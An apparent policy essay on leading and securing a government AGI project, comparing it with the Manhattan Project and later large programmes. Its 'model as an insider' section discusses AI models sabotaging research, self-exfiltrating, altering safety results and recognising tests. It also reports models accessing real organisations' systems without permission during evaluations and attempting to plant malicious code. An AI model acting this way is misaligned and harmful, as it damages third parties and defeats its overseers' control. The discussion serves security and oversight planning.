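Ordinary employers check criminal records and past jobs. Government investigators may also look at a person's finances, foreign contacts, drug use, mental health treatment and social media, and may use a polygraph. Gekker and colleagues want to adapt this kind of vetting for sensitive jobs at private labs. They point to North Korean operatives who have obtained American IT jobs under stolen identities. Several of them work for Irregular, a company that sells security services to labs and, as they disclose, could profit from their recommendations. But they warn that overly strict vetting can slow research and put off the best candidates.

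The government's vetting process may be too slow for an urgent project. National security officials told Harris and Harris that it also misses useful information, some of it public. Harris and Harris prefer faster checks by private firms, with an executive order to protect labs from wrongful dismissal suits. That would speed up hiring, but a researcher wrongly rejected by a private firm would have little recourse.

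Thiergart and colleagues suggest five tiers of vetting, matched to the job. New staff could start on less sensitive work after a basic check, while investigators spent longer checking anyone who would handle the model weights. This should work fairly well for weights, but less well for ideas that someone can pass on in conversation. Compartmentalisation, which gives each worker only the information their own task requires, would reduce these leaks, though the Manhattan Project used it and still had Soviet spies. It would also stop researchers from helping each other.

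The director's hardest security choice concerns foreign-born researchers. A senior researcher at a leading lab told Harris and Harris that well over half of its researchers came from abroad, and that a "pretty high portion" of employees were Chinese nationals. Former intelligence officers said that China pressures people, including some American citizens of Chinese descent, through their relatives and property in China.

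Excluding everyone born abroad would badly damage the project. If it needed 300 core researchers and that lab was typical, it would lose more than 150 of them, and some would probably join rivals. Harris and Harris don't recommend this, and want to expand a programme that helps US national laboratories employ foreigners.

The director would do better to ask about particular ties than to treat ancestry as a warning sign. Gekker and colleagues want staff to report suspicious contacts themselves. A researcher whose parents were visited by Chinese security officers is unlikely to report the visit if the probable result is dismissal, so the project would need to offer such people help, or at least a transfer to less sensitive work.

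### How much should the project keep secret?

Secrecy protects weights and ideas, but it also hides mistakes from people who might notice them. In July 2026, for example, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic searched its own cybersecurity tests, more than 141,000 according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). It found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. If OpenAI had kept its incident secret, Anthropic might have found these cases much later.

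A secret project would learn less from outsiders and share nothing with them. Gekker and colleagues observe that labs often don't learn of a failure at another lab until it happens again. The director would also need to hear from the project's staff, since the researchers who complained to Harris and Harris about poor security had usually gone to their managers first. Harris and Harris want strong protection for whistleblowers who disagree with their managers about whether a system can be controlled.

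Security also conflicts with democratic scrutiny. Harris and Harris recommend remote sites, partly because local records and freedom of information requests can reveal sensitive details. Residents and journalists would use those same records to find out what the government was building. Harris and Harris also recommend funding that does not expire at the end of each year, and admit that Congress would give up some of its power over the budget. Yet they insist that the project be democratically accountable.

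The project could reasonably keep the weights, the important ideas and the details of its defences secret, while showing elected overseers its costs, its rules and every serious incident. Overseers should also be able to challenge what the project withholds. Anthropic does something similar with its risk report on Mythos Preview, showing the redacted passages to an internal review team and some outsiders and asking them whether the redactions are appropriate.

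Mijares Torres (2026) reported in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella calls for 'emergency brake' on advanced AI* that the government's Super Intelligence Force told companies in October to disclose incidents immediately. Congress would have to decide whether the same duty applied to the government's own project, and who would receive the reports.

### Does defence require attack?

Harris and Harris argue that guards and vetting cannot protect the project unless it also runs operations against its rivals from the first day. No defense is perfect, they say, and the operators they interviewed believe nobody knows whether a capability works until it has been used against a real adversary. Harris and Harris expect China to wait until an American company is close to superintelligence, then steal the model and sabotage the original.

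Harris and Harris concede that attacking foreign AI projects risks escalation, but argue that building superintelligence would probably provoke retaliation anyway. Even so, a rival that already feels threatened can respond more violently when attacked. Schmidt, Hendrycks and Wang warn that a Manhattan Project would invite sabotage, and this applies even more to a project that commits sabotage itself. Harris and Harris also admit that tampering with a rival's models could trigger a loss of control, which the programme is meant to prevent.

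Deterrence is a more cautious alternative. Gekker and colleagues would have the government warn that theft or sabotage would bring consequences such as sanctions, while keeping some details private. A public declaration could advertise how valuable and vulnerable the project was, but a state can threaten to retaliate without constantly attacking.

A weaker version of the Gladstone claim holds, which is that the project would need people to look for spies inside it and follow its rivals' progress. Harris and Harris suggest that better intelligence on China might even let the United States choose not to build superintelligence, if nobody seemed likely to control it. Sabotage would make that choice harder by destroying the trust an agreement would require. In any case, the director should not be the one to order sabotage, because every delay to a rival would make the project look more successful.

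### The model as an insider

Thiergart and colleagues extend the idea of an insider threat from people to AI models, which might sabotage research or copy themselves out of the project. They regard this as a distinct kind of threat, although many of the defences against foreign states would also help against it. Anthropic's risk report considers a model that tampers with the organisation's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research.

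The concern became less theoretical in 2026, when Anthropic reported that its models had entered the systems of three real organisations during tests (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). An outside partner's test environment had an internet connection it should not have had. Anthropic attributes the models' behaviour partly to recklessness in pursuit of a narrow task and partly to motivated reasoning, in which the models may have explained away signs that the targets were real.

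The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had a similar incident. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and found that agents had acted without permission against real people and organisations. The agents ran on models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the most serious case was an attempt to put malicious code into a real software project.

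These were hacking tests with some safeguards switched off, so they are weak evidence of how often such things happen in ordinary use. But a state project would probably want models that could hack without those safeguards, especially if it adopted Gladstone's offensive strategy, so the test conditions might be routine there.

The incidents also show that a director would be responsible for security beyond the project's own buildings. Anthropic says that its internal security did not contribute to the three cases, but that its earlier work to strengthen security had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to a set of security practices.

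In October Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued that companies should treat powerful models as insider risks. Financial Express' *'Insider risks': Microsoft CEO demands kill switch mechanism for advanced AI models* quotes his reasoning that any capable actor with access to important systems, even one that isn't malicious, can make a mistake or fall under someone else's control. He therefore wants an authorised person to be able to stop a model mid-task. Microsoft sells AI models and infrastructure and also uses other companies' models, so it has reason to worry about these risks as both a supplier and a customer.

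The project would have to judge an AI model by its behaviour in tests, which the model might recognise as tests. It couldn't rely on the background checks used for employees, such as interviewing former neighbours or looking for parents whom a foreign government could threaten. A flaw in one copy of a model would probably be in all of them, whereas one employee's disloyalty is little evidence about the rest. If strict vetting left the project short of researchers, the director would be tempted to give their work to AI agents, which would need much of the access that the rejected applicants had been refused.

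## How were the leaders of the Manhattan Project chosen, and what did they do?

Leslie Groves, an army engineer, ran the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945. J. Robert Oppenheimer, a theoretical physicist, ran the project's laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, which designed the bombs. The Army chose Groves before the scientists in charge of the research had agreed to him, and Groves chose Oppenheimer although nobody he consulted was very enthusiastic.

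### How the Army picked Groves

Until 1942 civilian scientists ran the atomic research under Vannevar Bush, the engineer who headed the government's Office of Scientific Research and Development. The next step needed factories, so Bush arranged for the Army Corps of Engineers to build them. The Corps gave the job to Colonel James Marshall. *The Manhattan Project*, an official history (Gosling, 2010), describes Marshall as a cautious officer who delayed buying an excellent site in Tennessee while the scientists pressed him to buy it at once. He also failed to get a high enough priority for scarce materials such as steel. Robert Seidel's *Groves takes command* (Sciencemadness) adds that Marshall and his deputy, Kenneth Nichols, felt unable to tell the scientists' technical judgments from their personal preferences.

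Bush wanted to set up a supervising committee first and let it choose a new leader, but the Army chose one before he could. General Brehon Somervell, who ran army supply, recommended Groves, and Somervell's chief of staff, General Wilhelm Styer, gave Groves the job on 17 September 1942. The Army's chief of staff, the secretary of war and President Roosevelt still had to approve the appointment. According to Y-12 National Security Complex's *Final decisions that led to Y-12*, Groves visited Bush the same day and told him he was in charge. Bush thought Groves lacked the rank and tact for the job and wrote, "I fear we are in the soup!" As Groves recalled in Voices of the Manhattan Project's *General Leslie Groves's Interview*, Styer replied that Groves might be hard to get along with but would get the job done.

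Somervell and Styer had good evidence for that. Groves's biographer, Robert Norris, describes him as the officer responsible for all army construction inside the United States, including the Pentagon. In July 1942 that work employed a million men and cost $720 million. Groves thought people underrated this part of his experience. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *General Leslie Groves's Interview*, he said that most officers learned to agonise over $100, whereas an engineer with an idle dredge costing $1,000 a day had to decide at once.

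Groves didn't want the job. He had hoped for a command overseas, and what he knew of the science did not impress him. He asked to be promoted to brigadier general before he formally took over, because he expected academic scientists to care about rank, and he later decided that they cared about it more than soldiers did. He received the promotion on 23 September.

The Army could therefore judge him by his long record of building things, but nobody had seen him manage physicists or advise on the use of a new weapon. Nobody was asking him to do either in September 1942.

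### The first weeks

On 18 September Nichols went to see Edgar Sengier, a Belgian mining executive who had shipped about 1,250 tons of very rich uranium ore from the Congo to a warehouse on Staten Island. According to Book Summaries' outline of Groves's 1962 memoir, *Now It Can Be Told*, Sengier had tried three times that year to interest the State Department. Nichols bought the ore in an hour, on a handshake, and left the written contract for later.

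The next day Groves approved the Tennessee site, about 52,000 acres at what became Oak Ridge. He also visited Donald Nelson, whose War Production Board decided who got scarce materials. Groves brought a letter for Nelson to sign that gave the project the top priority rating, AAA. Nelson refused until Groves threatened to go to the president, which the Y-12 National Security Complex describes as a bluff. On 23 September Groves left a meeting with the secretary of war to catch a train to Tennessee, while his superiors were still deciding how to supervise him. Somervell told him afterwards that leaving was the smartest thing anybody ever did.

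None of this required knowledge of physics. Other people had recommended the Tennessee site, and Sengier had been looking for a buyer. Groves had followed the project from his construction post, so he already knew what was holding it up. His own contribution was to commit money before the details were settled and to confront another agency when he needed to.

The work was less familiar to Groves at the Chicago laboratory, which he first visited on 5 October. He asked how accurately the scientists could estimate the material needed for one bomb, and they said to within a factor of ten. If their best guess was 100 pounds, the true figure might be 10 or 1,000. In his memoir, excerpted in Isegoria's *Nothing would be more fatal to success* (2025), Groves compares himself to a caterer told to expect between ten and a thousand guests. He went ahead despite the uncertainty. That afternoon he and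 the scientists chose helium from four possible ways of cooling a reactor, and within three months they had replaced it with water.

By mid-November the project had abandoned one of its four methods of making bomb material and was taking the other three to full-scale plants without building pilot plants first. On 1 December Groves told the chemical company DuPont to start designing and building for plutonium production, a day before the first controlled chain reaction showed that a reactor would work.

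Choosing the wrong coolant wasted some time and money, a loss Groves could accept, but a chain reaction could endanger people nearby. Arthur Compton, who headed the Chicago laboratory, had decided to build the experimental reactor under a stadium stand in the city without telling Groves or the scientific committee. When they found out, Groves and several scientists spent a few days assessing the danger and concluded it was small, so Groves let Compton continue. He was more cautious about the much larger production reactors. After a DuPont executive warned that an explosion near Knoxville could disrupt war production and prompt a congressional investigation, Groves moved the plutonium works to Hanford, a thinly populated part of Washington State.

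### Choosing Oppenheimer

Compton put Oppenheimer in charge of the bomb's physics in June 1942. That autumn, Oppenheimer and others urged Groves to bring the scattered design work together in one isolated laboratory. Groves agreed, and in mid-October he asked Oppenheimer to lead it.

In the pages of his memoir reproduced in Isegoria's *He had had almost no administrative experience of any kind* (2025), Groves writes that he trusted Oppenheimer with theory but had no idea how he would handle experiments or administration. The heads of the project's three main laboratories all had Nobel Prizes, and many scientists thought the new director should have one too, but Oppenheimer did not. Groves thought the job called for an experimental physicist and was sure that Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley could do it. But Lawrence was developing one of the methods of separating uranium, and Groves believed the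 method would fail without him. Groves asked the members of the committee that supervised him to suggest someone better than Oppenheimer, but after some weeks none of them had.

So Groves chose partly by elimination, but Oppenheimer was not obscure. He held two professorships and had joined the National Academy of Sciences in 1941, according to Connaughton and Smith's *Oppenheimer & Groves*. *General Leslie R. Groves* (Mitchell, 2023) says Groves wanted someone with a broad knowledge of physics rather than a specialist.

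The security officers objected to clearing Oppenheimer because he had friends and relatives with ties to the Communist Party. Groves read the original reports himself instead of relying on the officers' conclusions. On 20 July 1943 he ordered them to clear Oppenheimer "irrespective of the information which you have", and called him absolutely essential. Groves explained in his memoir that he thought Oppenheimer's potential value outweighed any risk, and that he wanted to end the discussion. By then the laboratory had been open for several months, so refusing clearance would have meant removing a director already at work.

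Groves's choice of Oppenheimer succeeded. The physicist Isidor Rabi called it a stroke of genius by Groves, who was not generally considered a genius. Edward Teller, who testified against Oppenheimer, still wrote in his introduction to Groves's memoir that no other laboratory director he knew came close to Oppenheimer. But the choice was a gamble, and one good result doesn't show that Groves had a method for finding good directors.

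At the 1954 hearing that led to Oppenheimer losing his clearance, Groves testified that he would no longer clear him under the Atomic Energy Act, which was passed after Groves first cleared him. As Groves read it, the Act did not allow officials to weigh a person's usefulness against a reasonable suspicion of danger.

### Who did what

Groves ran the project from a Washington office that began with two rooms and had only seven a year later. He oversaw the bomb laboratory himself and left much of the daily management to Nichols, who replaced Colonel Marshall as head of the engineer district in 1943.

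| Site | Work | Who was in charge | Main operator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Los Alamos | Designing the bombs | Oppenheimer, who answered to Groves | University of California |
| Oak Ridge | Separating uranium | Nichols | Several companies, including Tennessee Eastman |
| Hanford | Making plutonium | Groves and Nichols, with Colonel Franklin Matthias on site | DuPont |
| Chicago | Reactor research | Compton, whom Nichols supervised | University of Chicago |

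Groves gave Nichols responsibility for the Chicago laboratory because he could see that Compton liked Nichols better. He used two scientists, Richard Tolman and Bush's deputy James Conant, as part-time advisers who could spend days on a technical problem he had no time to study. Conant had suggested the arrangement, expecting it to ease relations with Los Alamos. Groves recalled that it also made the scientists there feel close to him.

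Groves mostly went wherever work was going badly. He wrote in his memoir that authority always went with responsibility and that the delegation was "absolute and without reservation", a passage Winter quotes in an essay on the memoir's management lessons. That is hard to reconcile with his warning to Nichols that he would interfere all the time. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Nichols called him "the biggest S.O.B. I have ever worked for" and described him as abrasive, sarcastic and egotistical. Nichols added that he would still choose Groves as his boss if he had to do it all again.

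Oppenheimer's job was to keep track of the whole scientific problem. In the summer of 1944, measurements showed that the simple gun design, which fires one piece of material into another, would not work with plutonium from the reactors. He reorganised the laboratory around implosion, a much harder design that squeezes the plutonium with explosives. A construction manager could not have judged whether implosion was feasible. Norris thinks Oppenheimer and Groves got on because each saw in the other something he needed for the same goal. Oppenheimer could be sarcastic with people who thought slowly, but he answered Groves's questions patiently.

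Industrial companies did most of the building. Some Chicago scientists told Groves that they could design and build the plutonium plant themselves if he gave them 50 to 100 junior engineers and draftsmen. The job took 45,000 construction workers at its peak. Groves had by then turned to DuPont, whose managers told him that mass production of plutonium by 1945 was possible but unlikely. The company accepted a fee of one dollar, and the government took on the unusual risks.

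The project employed about 130,000 people at its peak in 1944 and cost more than $2 billion, though Bush's December 1942 report to Roosevelt had itemised only $500 million. Los Alamos accounted for roughly 4% of spending up to the end of 1945. Norris argues that the fame of a few scientists has distorted the story, and *Groves and the Scientists* (Goldberg 1995) likewise treats the scientists' work as one crucial part among many. The figures support both accounts of how the effort was divided, but they don't show that the work at Los Alamos was easier to replace than the rest.

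Groves ends the memoir with his own explanation of why the project succeeded:

- It had a clear objective.
- Each part of it had a specific task.
- Direction was firm at every level, and authority went with responsibility.
- It used existing organisations wherever it could instead of building new ones.
- It had the government's full backing and the resources of American science and industry.

Roosevelt provided the objective and the political backing, and the industry already existed. Groves's own achievement was to organise them, and another director could probably learn that from him. The list leaves out luck, such as Sengier having moved the ore to New York before the project existed.

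### Who supervised Groves?

The Military Policy Committee, which was supposed to oversee Groves, consisted of Bush (with Conant as his alternate), Styer and Admiral William Purnell. An earlier proposal had nine members, but Groves argued for three because he could keep three people informed. Secretary of War Henry Stimson first named Groves as the Army's member, then gave the seat to Styer later that day.

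The committee's control soon weakened. Groves, who wrote its minutes, said in 1965 that the early ones recorded decisions the members had made. Later minutes, he said, also listed decisions that he reported to them, and this list grew until the members decided almost nothing at the last few meetings.

His superiors in the Army asked for even less. Groves took one report to the president in December 1942. He wrote the next in a hurry in August 1943, when he heard that Roosevelt and Churchill were about to discuss the bomb in Quebec. It arrived too late, and General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, had it put in a safe. Groves said that in Marshall's place he would have demanded reports, and that nobody should have let him go "freewheeling". He thought Somervell had encouraged this by telling the others to expect results and some friction, so the drive they had chosen him for became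 a reason not to check on him.

Meanwhile Groves's job grew beyond the factories, which were his only responsibility at first. As Bush's research contracts ran out, the project replaced them with its own, so gradually that some of the people involved never noticed when the Army took control. Groves describes this transfer with some satisfaction in the foreword to his memoir, which appears in Isegoria's *We made certain that each member of the project thoroughly understood his part* (2025). By 1945 he was selecting target cities and preparing the orders to bomb them, subject to approval. A superior who paid attention could still stop him. Stimson removed Kyoto from the target list and kept it off, though Groves repeatedly argued for including it.

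Congress had almost no chance to do the same. Groves explained that an appropriation bill might list $55 million for something that cost $50 million, and the other $5 million would go to the bomb. A few leaders of Congress knew and told their colleagues not to ask. Harry Truman, who as a senator had agreed not to investigate the project, received his first full briefing on 25 April 1945, 13 days after he became president. The secrecy prevented legislators from discussing what the bomb was for, but it does not seem to have hidden waste or theft, since the government's chief auditor later praised the project's accounts.

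Groves also went more than two years without anyone ready to take his place. The memoir, in the pages reproduced in Isegoria's *Our country would have been much better off* (2025), lists this among his own mistakes. When he proposed flying to London in December 1944, Stimson forbade it and told him, "You can't be replaced." Groves then recruited General Thomas Farrell, after giving Nichols a veto over the candidates. After the war, Groves told Congress that no one person should hold the power he had held.

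### The spies

At least three people at Los Alamos passed secrets to the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came with the British team, gave away a detailed description of the implosion bomb. Theodore Hall, who was 18 when he arrived from Harvard, volunteered information about the same design. David Greenglass, an army machinist, supplied sketches of parts for it. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely resembled the one that destroyed Nagasaki.

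Groves relaxed compartmentalisation at Los Alamos because Oppenheimer insisted that scientists needed to discuss each other's problems, so the Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs learned a great deal. Stricter compartmentalisation would have hindered Fuchs but also slowed the work on implosion, where physicists, chemists and explosives experts depended on each other. A director under orders to finish quickly will usually accept that kind of security risk.

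Better vetting might have caught Fuchs and Greenglass, both of whom had communist pasts. Groves took the British government's word for Fuchs. But a rule that excluded anyone with communist connections would also have excluded Oppenheimer. Groves read Oppenheimer's file closely and made an exception for him, but he couldn't do that for thousands of employees.

### The scientists who objected

Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist who had helped start the American programme, became its most persistent critic. Groves disliked him from the beginning. In the 1965 interviews, Groves called him "a distinct menace to our success", mainly because of Szilard's influence on Eugene Wigner, a leading reactor designer.

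In June 1945 a committee of Chicago scientists led by James Franck, a Nobel laureate, warned that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and make international control harder. The Franck report proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place first. Stimson's advisers referred the question to four senior project scientists: Oppenheimer, Compton, Lawrence and Enrico Fermi. They replied within days that they saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use.

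Szilard then wrote a petition to Truman, which 70 people at Chicago signed in July. The signers asked the president not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen the surrender terms in detail and refused them, and to weigh the moral responsibility even then. Oppenheimer discouraged colleagues from circulating it at Los Alamos. The signed copies went through Compton and Nichols to Groves, whose office delivered them to Stimson's office on 1 August. The order to drop the bombs had gone out a week earlier, and Truman never saw the petition.

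Groves did not decide the matter alone. Stimson and Truman's other advisers already favoured using the bomb, so delivering the criticism promptly might have changed nothing. But Groves controlled how the criticism reached the president, even though he wanted the project to succeed and disliked its chief critic.

He did require anyone in the project who thought something would delay the bomb by even a day to bypass their superiors and telephone him directly. Staff who thought the project was making a mistake had no similar channel, and nothing like the emergency stop that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes.

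### After Germany stopped being a rival

Fear of a German bomb started the programme. In late 1944 Alsos, a scientific intelligence mission that Groves had helped to set up, found documents in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from building one. The project did not slow down. Stimson had told Groves to produce the weapon as early as possible in order to end the war, and Japan was still fighting. Norris writes that Groves put speed above everything else in his decisions. Groves's orders did not require him to ask whether the original reason still applied, and he kept to his task. Any decision to reconsider the project was up to Roosevelt and Stimson, and neither ordered a review.

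Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team, had joined the project only because he feared that Hitler would get the bomb. Four decades later, he published his recollection of hearing Groves say over dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. No other record of the conversation confirms this. Rotblat left Los Alamos in December 1944, once he knew that the Germans had given up on building a bomb. The authorities let him go on condition that he did not discuss his reasons, so he told his colleagues that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

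## What do four later programmes show about their leaders?

Groves and Oppenheimer led one wartime project in almost complete secrecy. Four later programmes gave their leaders quite different powers and left fuller public records. The US Navy's reactor programme and the Covid vaccine programme largely achieved their goals, while a giant particle accelerator in Texas and a European attempt to simulate the human brain did not.

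### Naval Reactors

Fuel limited the range of diesel-electric submarines, and they had to surface often to recharge their batteries. In 1948 the Navy set up a programme to power its ships with nuclear reactors. Its leader, Hyman Rickover, was a career officer who had built his reputation by running larger and larger projects. He stayed until 31 January 1982, according to NR-HA, a website about the programme.

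Rickover's powers are easiest to see in Executive Order 12344, which President Reagan signed the day after Rickover retired. Reagan wanted to keep the programme as Rickover had built it. The order puts the director in charge of the reactors from research and design through testing and refuelling to disposal (Reagan Library, 1982). The director also supervises two laboratories, sets and enforces the safety standards, and has a say in choosing the people who supervise, operate or maintain the reactors.

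Rickover chose his staff himself and interviewed every officer who wanted to join, according to Williams (2026) in *Hyman Rickover and the Legacy of Naval Nuclear Propulsion*. He seated candidates in a chair with shortened front legs, so that they kept sliding forward, and watched how they coped. He disliked answers meant to please him. A director who depends on staff to report bad news has good reason to look for candour. But Williams doesn't compare the officers Rickover accepted with those he turned away, so it's hard to tell how much the interviews contributed.

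The first nuclear submarine, *Nautilus*, put to sea in January 1955, and by 1960 nuclear submarines armed with Polaris missiles were on patrol. The Navy's ships have since covered more than 179 million miles on nuclear power without a reactor accident or radioactive release that harmed people or the environment.

Williams served on submarines, calls Rickover a personal hero, and now runs the National Nuclear Security Administration, which supports the programme alongside the Navy. He is biased in Rickover's favour, which makes his account of the drawbacks more convincing. Congress respected Rickover, but he was "widely despised" in the Navy and the defence industry, where he made enemies by being abrasive and unforgiving. He retired unwillingly at 82, after leading the programme for more than 33 years, so nobody could be sure how it would run without him.

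Reagan's order kept the strong director but set rules for the post:

- The director serves for eight years, and the president must approve the appointment.
- The energy secretary and the navy secretary can end the term early or extend it, but only if both agree.
- One person holds the job in both departments and has direct access to both secretaries.
- The director can be a civilian or a naval officer, but must have technical training and experience in naval nuclear propulsion.

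The director's eight-year term spans two presidential elections, and a navy secretary who resents an expensive safety ruling can't act alone to dismiss the director. This protection is limited because both secretaries work for the president. In 1984 Congress gave the order the force of law. The U.S. Code's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* section keeps it in force "until changed by law", so a later president cannot simply cancel it. Another section, *Deputy Administrator for Naval Reactors*, makes the director a deputy head of the agency that Williams runs.

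Navy ships have run on nuclear power for about 71 years, and Rickover was in charge for only the first 27, so his personality can't fully explain the safety record. He may have built an organisation that works without him, which is arguably a greater achievement. There is no similar programme under a milder director to compare it with.

The Navy's director builds the reactors and also enforces their safety standards. That would worry Hastings-Woodhouse, who wants an outside board to judge safety in an AGI project. The arrangement has worked for reactors, which engineers understand well. Its success is weaker evidence that it would work for AI models, which still surprise the people who train them.

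### Operation Warp Speed

The Trump administration announced Operation Warp Speed on 15 May 2020 as a partnership between the health and defence departments. Its target was 300 million doses of a Covid vaccine, with the first available by January 2021.

The programme had two leaders. Moncef Slaoui, the chief adviser, had learned how to judge a vaccine during 29 years at the drug company GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), where he led work on vaccines against cervical cancer, malaria and shingles. General Gustave Perna, the chief operating officer, had commanded the part of the Army that keeps it supplied, so he knew how to move enormous quantities of goods.

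They also had a lot of money. According to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by Congress's auditors, the two departments had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020. They backed six vaccines using several technologies, so that one approach could fail without ending the programme. Companies started large-scale manufacturing while trials were still running. This saved time without giving the public an unproven vaccine, but the money spent on doses would be wasted if a vaccine failed its trial.

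The military helped with production. The Army Corps of Engineers oversaw construction at vaccine factories, and officials used the Defense Production Act to give priority to 18 supply contracts. They also asked for 16 Defense Department staff to check quality at two factories until the owners could hire their own.

Slaoui and Perna could not authorise a vaccine, because that decision belonged to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines. Every company still tested its vaccine on a small group before starting large trials, and the FDA waited for results that included about two months of monitoring after the second dose.

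The first Americans received their injections on 14 December 2020, seven months after the launch. The two authorised vaccines, from Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna, were about 95% effective in trials. But production fell short, and by the end of January companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a fifth of the target.

Slaoui and Perna can't take credit for all of this. The first clinical trials had begun by the end of March, before the programme existed, and some companies could reuse data from earlier vaccines built on the same technology. GAO found that development mostly followed the usual steps, with some overlapping or compressed. The programme contributed by paying for work early and clearing obstacles to manufacturing, which is valuable but takes a different skill from discovering something.

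#### Slaoui's shares

Federal officials normally have to disclose their finances and sell any investments connected with their work. Slaoui said he would not take the job on those terms, so the government hired him as a consultant, through a firm called Advanced Decision Vectors, for $1. This meant he did not have to sign the usual ethics agreements or publish his holdings (NPR, 2020).

ProPublica's *Trump's Vaccine Czar Refuses to Give Up Stock in Drug Company* reports that he sold shares worth $12 million and left Moderna's board, but he kept about $10 million in GSK shares, which he called his retirement. GSK was developing a vaccine with Sanofi and could receive up to $2.1 billion in government support.

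Slaoui promised to give any increase in the value of his GSK shares to the National Institutes of Health, but his contract let him delay the donation until both he and his wife, then 50, had died. The contract also counted only gains beyond those of an index of drug company shares. If GSK's shares and the index had both risen by half, Slaoui would have gained about $5 million and owed nothing.

A House committee later obtained records showing that he also owned shares in Lonza, which had a contract to manufacture Moderna's vaccine. The health department had said that he had no other holdings in companies working on Covid products.

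*Warren, Blumenthal, Jayapal Obtain and Release Troubling New Information* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2020) calls for Slaoui to become a government employee, bound by the ordinary rules. The campaign group Public Citizen filed ethics complaints, but its *HHS Feels Heat on Vaccine Development Conflicts of Interest* reports that the health department's inspector general took no action on the first. The department told critics that its ethics officers had found the arrangement compliant. Slaoui said it pained him that anyone could think he had taken the job to enrich himself or former colleagues.

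None of this shows that he favoured GSK. The first two authorised vaccines came from its competitors, and GSK's shares had fallen by September 2020. But Lonza benefited from Moderna's success, and outsiders could not check whether his investments had influenced his advice. His legal status as a contractor was also awkward. ProPublica notes that contractors are not supposed to have as much authority as employees, yet the administration presented him as a leader of the programme.

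The government might have lost Slaoui if it had insisted on the usual rules. Nobody can say whether an equally capable person without the shares would have accepted. An AGI project that recruited its director from a frontier lab would probably face the same problem, with more money at stake.

The Special Competitive Studies Project's plan for an AI computing cluster follows Operation Warp Speed in having a general, but it gives no one the job Moncef Slaoui had there, which was to judge the science.

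### The Superconducting Super Collider

The Super Collider was meant to smash protons together in an 87-kilometre circular tunnel south of Dallas. Physicists hoped to find the Higgs boson, a particle that theory predicted, and the Reagan administration wanted to restore American leadership in the field. The planned energy was more than 20 times that of the most powerful machine at Fermilab, the national particle physics laboratory near Chicago.

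The Universities Research Association (URA), a consortium of 66 research universities, was the only bidder for the contract to build and run the Superconducting Super Collider. It chose Roy Schwitters, a Harvard physicist who had helped lead a large detector project at Fermilab. His scientific record was excellent, but leading a detector project is a much smaller job than building a new laboratory costing billions of dollars.

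The consortium's board already knew Schwitters, who had been a member. In interviews recorded by the historian Michael Riordan (*Roy Schwitters*), he could not recall being formally interviewed for the job. The board passed over Maury Tigner, who had led the collider's design group. Members of that group complained to Schwitters that nobody had properly asked for their views, and most of its senior people did not follow him to Texas. So the choice of director lost the project some of the people who knew the machine best, although many established physicists were also reluctant to move there.

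#### Who was in charge?

Schwitters and the Energy Department were arguing before he started. Physics Today reported in February 1989 that contract talks had nearly collapsed because he and URA's president objected to the department's attempts to micromanage the project. Under the compromise, the department could still impose basic management decisions, including the choice of subcontractors, but it had to specify them, and URA then had 30 days to state its position before carrying them out. Schwitters later recalled that the department cut salaries he had already agreed with recruits, sometimes by only a few thousand dollars.

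Riordan, quoted in Scientific American's *The Supercollider That Never Was*, thinks the department was partly right to doubt that particle physicists could manage something so large. He writes in *A bridge too far* (Riordan, 2016) that until 1992 the project had a succession of acting or ineffectual managers who could not cope. In late 1990 the energy secretary, James Watkins, had Edward Siskin put into the management to take control from the physicists. Siskin and other engineers from the defence industry ran projects differently from the physicists, and the two groups clashed.

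They clashed over bookkeeping in particular. The contract required a cost-and-schedule control system, which compares each task's planned cost with what it has cost so far and predicts the final bill. URA gave the system low priority. Rezendes (1993), in *Superconducting Super Collider's Total Estimated Cost Will Exceed $11 Billion*, told Congress that the first monthly report had arrived in December 1992, almost four years after the contract. The figures were still unreliable six months later.

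#### The rising bill

| Date of estimate | Total cost | Expected completion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1987 | $5.3 billion | 1996 |
| January 1991 | $8.25 billion | 1999 |
| June 1993 | More than $11 billion | About 2002 |

The last increase was only partly the laboratory's fault. The Energy Department had left out $1.2 billion that it expected other sources to pay, including most of the cost of the detectors. The administration also wanted to spread the spending over three more years, which would add at least $1.6 billion. Adding both to $8.25 billion gives $11.05 billion.

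URA and the department hid problems by recording them late. In July 1991 URA signed two magnet development contracts for $117 million more than planned. It did not begin to recognise the increase formally until April 1993, because it had hoped to save the money elsewhere. Meanwhile, GAO found that construction and engineering were on course to exceed their $1.25 billion baseline by $630 million, or about half.

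The project also counted on $1.7 billion from other countries. By December 1992 it had received about $15 million, less than 1% of that.

#### Why Congress cancelled it

Congress ended the project in October 1993, after about $2 billion of spending. Four years earlier, the House had voted 331 to 92 to build it.

Schwitters blamed the budget deficit, the end of the Cold War and hostility to science. In a talk reported in Moreau's *Supercollider Discussed*, he said that critics had manipulated the cost figures and that a realistic total was between $6 billion and $8 billion. That is hard to accept, since the department's own estimate had passed $8 billion in 1991. His political explanation is better supported. According to *Looking Back* (1993), a review by the American Institute of Physics, 81 of the 113 new House members who took part in the key vote opposed the collider. Many had won their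 seats by promising to cut spending.

The same review notes that the space station had many of the same problems but survived, probably because it supported more jobs in more places. Bad management alone was therefore not enough to end a large project.

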